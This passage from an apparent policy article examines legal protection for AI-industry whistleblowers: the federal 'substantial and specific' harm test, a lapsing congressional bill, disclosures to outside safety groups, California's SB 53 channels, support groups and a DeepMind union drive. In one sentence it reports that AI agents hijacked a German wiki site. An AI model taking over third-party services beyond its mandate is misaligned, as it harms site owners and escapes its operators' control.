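The phrase "substantial and specific" comes from the law that protects federal employees. It can be hard to apply, as the case of Teresa Chambers shows. In 2003 Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and the government dismissed her in 2004. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

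Under this test the nerve agent engineer has a good argument on severity and timing, since a release in two weeks could contribute to many deaths. The company would dispute the likelihood, because a user would still have to want to kill people and obtain the ingredients. A warning that some future model might escape human control within ten years would be much weaker, even if it came from an excellent researcher with good reasons for it. The bill would therefore help most with warnings about particular tests, models and security flaws, and less with the long-term predictions that have attracted the most attention.

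Critics also point out that the bill offers no financial rewards and does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside experts. A member of Congress may lack staff who can interpret a technical report. Beri and Baker studied past whistleblowers to inform a different remedy, a dedicated office that could receive and assess technical reports from AI whistleblowers.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Newer bills that would regulate frontier AI directly had not become law either. If one of them set binding safety standards, it might help whistleblowers even without a section on whistleblowing, because it would make a greater number of dangerous decisions illegal, and ordinary whistleblower laws would cover reports of those decisions.

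### Should a safety group count?

Before the three people dismissed by OpenAI had given their side, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said he had no firm opinion on whether the company had acted rightly. But he said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them.

There are good reasons to agree with him. Anyone can start an organisation and call it a safety group. Unlike a regulator, a private group may have no public duty and no legal limits on what it does with a secret. People also move between these groups and AI companies. Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined. Someone who learned a company's model design from a worried friend could be working for its competitor the next year. If the law protected employees who gave such information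 to any outsider they trusted, the company could not dismiss even an employee who trusted the wrong person.

Outside groups often understand the evidence better than officials do, and sometimes find what a company has not disclosed. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months. An employee who doesn't know whether a test result is alarming may need to ask an outside expert before deciding whether to report it to the attorney general. Karl Koch, who runs a support group for AI insiders, points out that Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea in September, and that weeks later OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with outsiders (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). A company can invite evaluators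 through an approved channel and forbid private chats without contradicting itself, but its employees need to know which conversations are allowed.

British law offers a possible compromise. It lists the bodies to which workers may make protected disclosures, including a private charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. California could name a few evaluators that met its standards for security and independence. Employees could then consult METR, for example, without gaining a right to tell anyone they liked. The chosen groups would have to accept enforceable duties of confidentiality, and a company they criticised would probably accuse the state of favouring its opponents.

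American law already protects civil servants more broadly. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to save money by removing marshals from some long flights, shortly after it had warned of a hijacking plot. The government dropped the plan and later dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the whistleblower law could protect his disclosure, because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden it. An AI engineer who told a reporter about a cancelled weapons test would have no comparable protection.

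### Channels, support groups and a union

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal process through which safety employees can report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. These rules address a weakness of internal channels, where a manager can accept a report and do nothing. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring reached executives, but a quarterly report might also have reached the board, though the directors could still have decided that the launch date mattered more.

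OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, so outsiders can at least read it. Employees can cite a written policy if managers ignore it, though the company still runs the process. Korbak and colleagues asked for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a simpler measure that would have helped in their own case.

Several groups now help insiders who don't want to raise a concern with their employer first. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative lets people ask questions without including confidential information, then finds independent experts to answer them. An engineer could ask how many failed tests of a certain kind would normally delay a launch, without naming the model. Psst, which Amber Scorah helped to found, keeps an encrypted "digital safe" for information from insiders. Its lawyers can look for other deposits about the same problem,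 so that no one has to come forward alone. Koch, Scorah and Turner, who wrote the article about OpenAI together, advise insiders but also advocate stronger protection for whistleblowers. The same laws still apply to insiders who use these services. An insider who gives evidence of a crime to a support group's lawyer may have immunity for disclosing the trade secrets in it, but probably not for giving the same file to the group's researchers.

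In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of Google's military contracts. The drive led to a union vote. British workers may bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing whether or not their employer recognises the union, and an employer may not dismiss them for belonging to one. But an employer compelled by law to recognise a union normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore recognise the union and still refuse to discuss weapons or the safety of its models. The union could publish members' concerns under its own name, which would protect an individual engineer as long as many colleagues knew the same facts.
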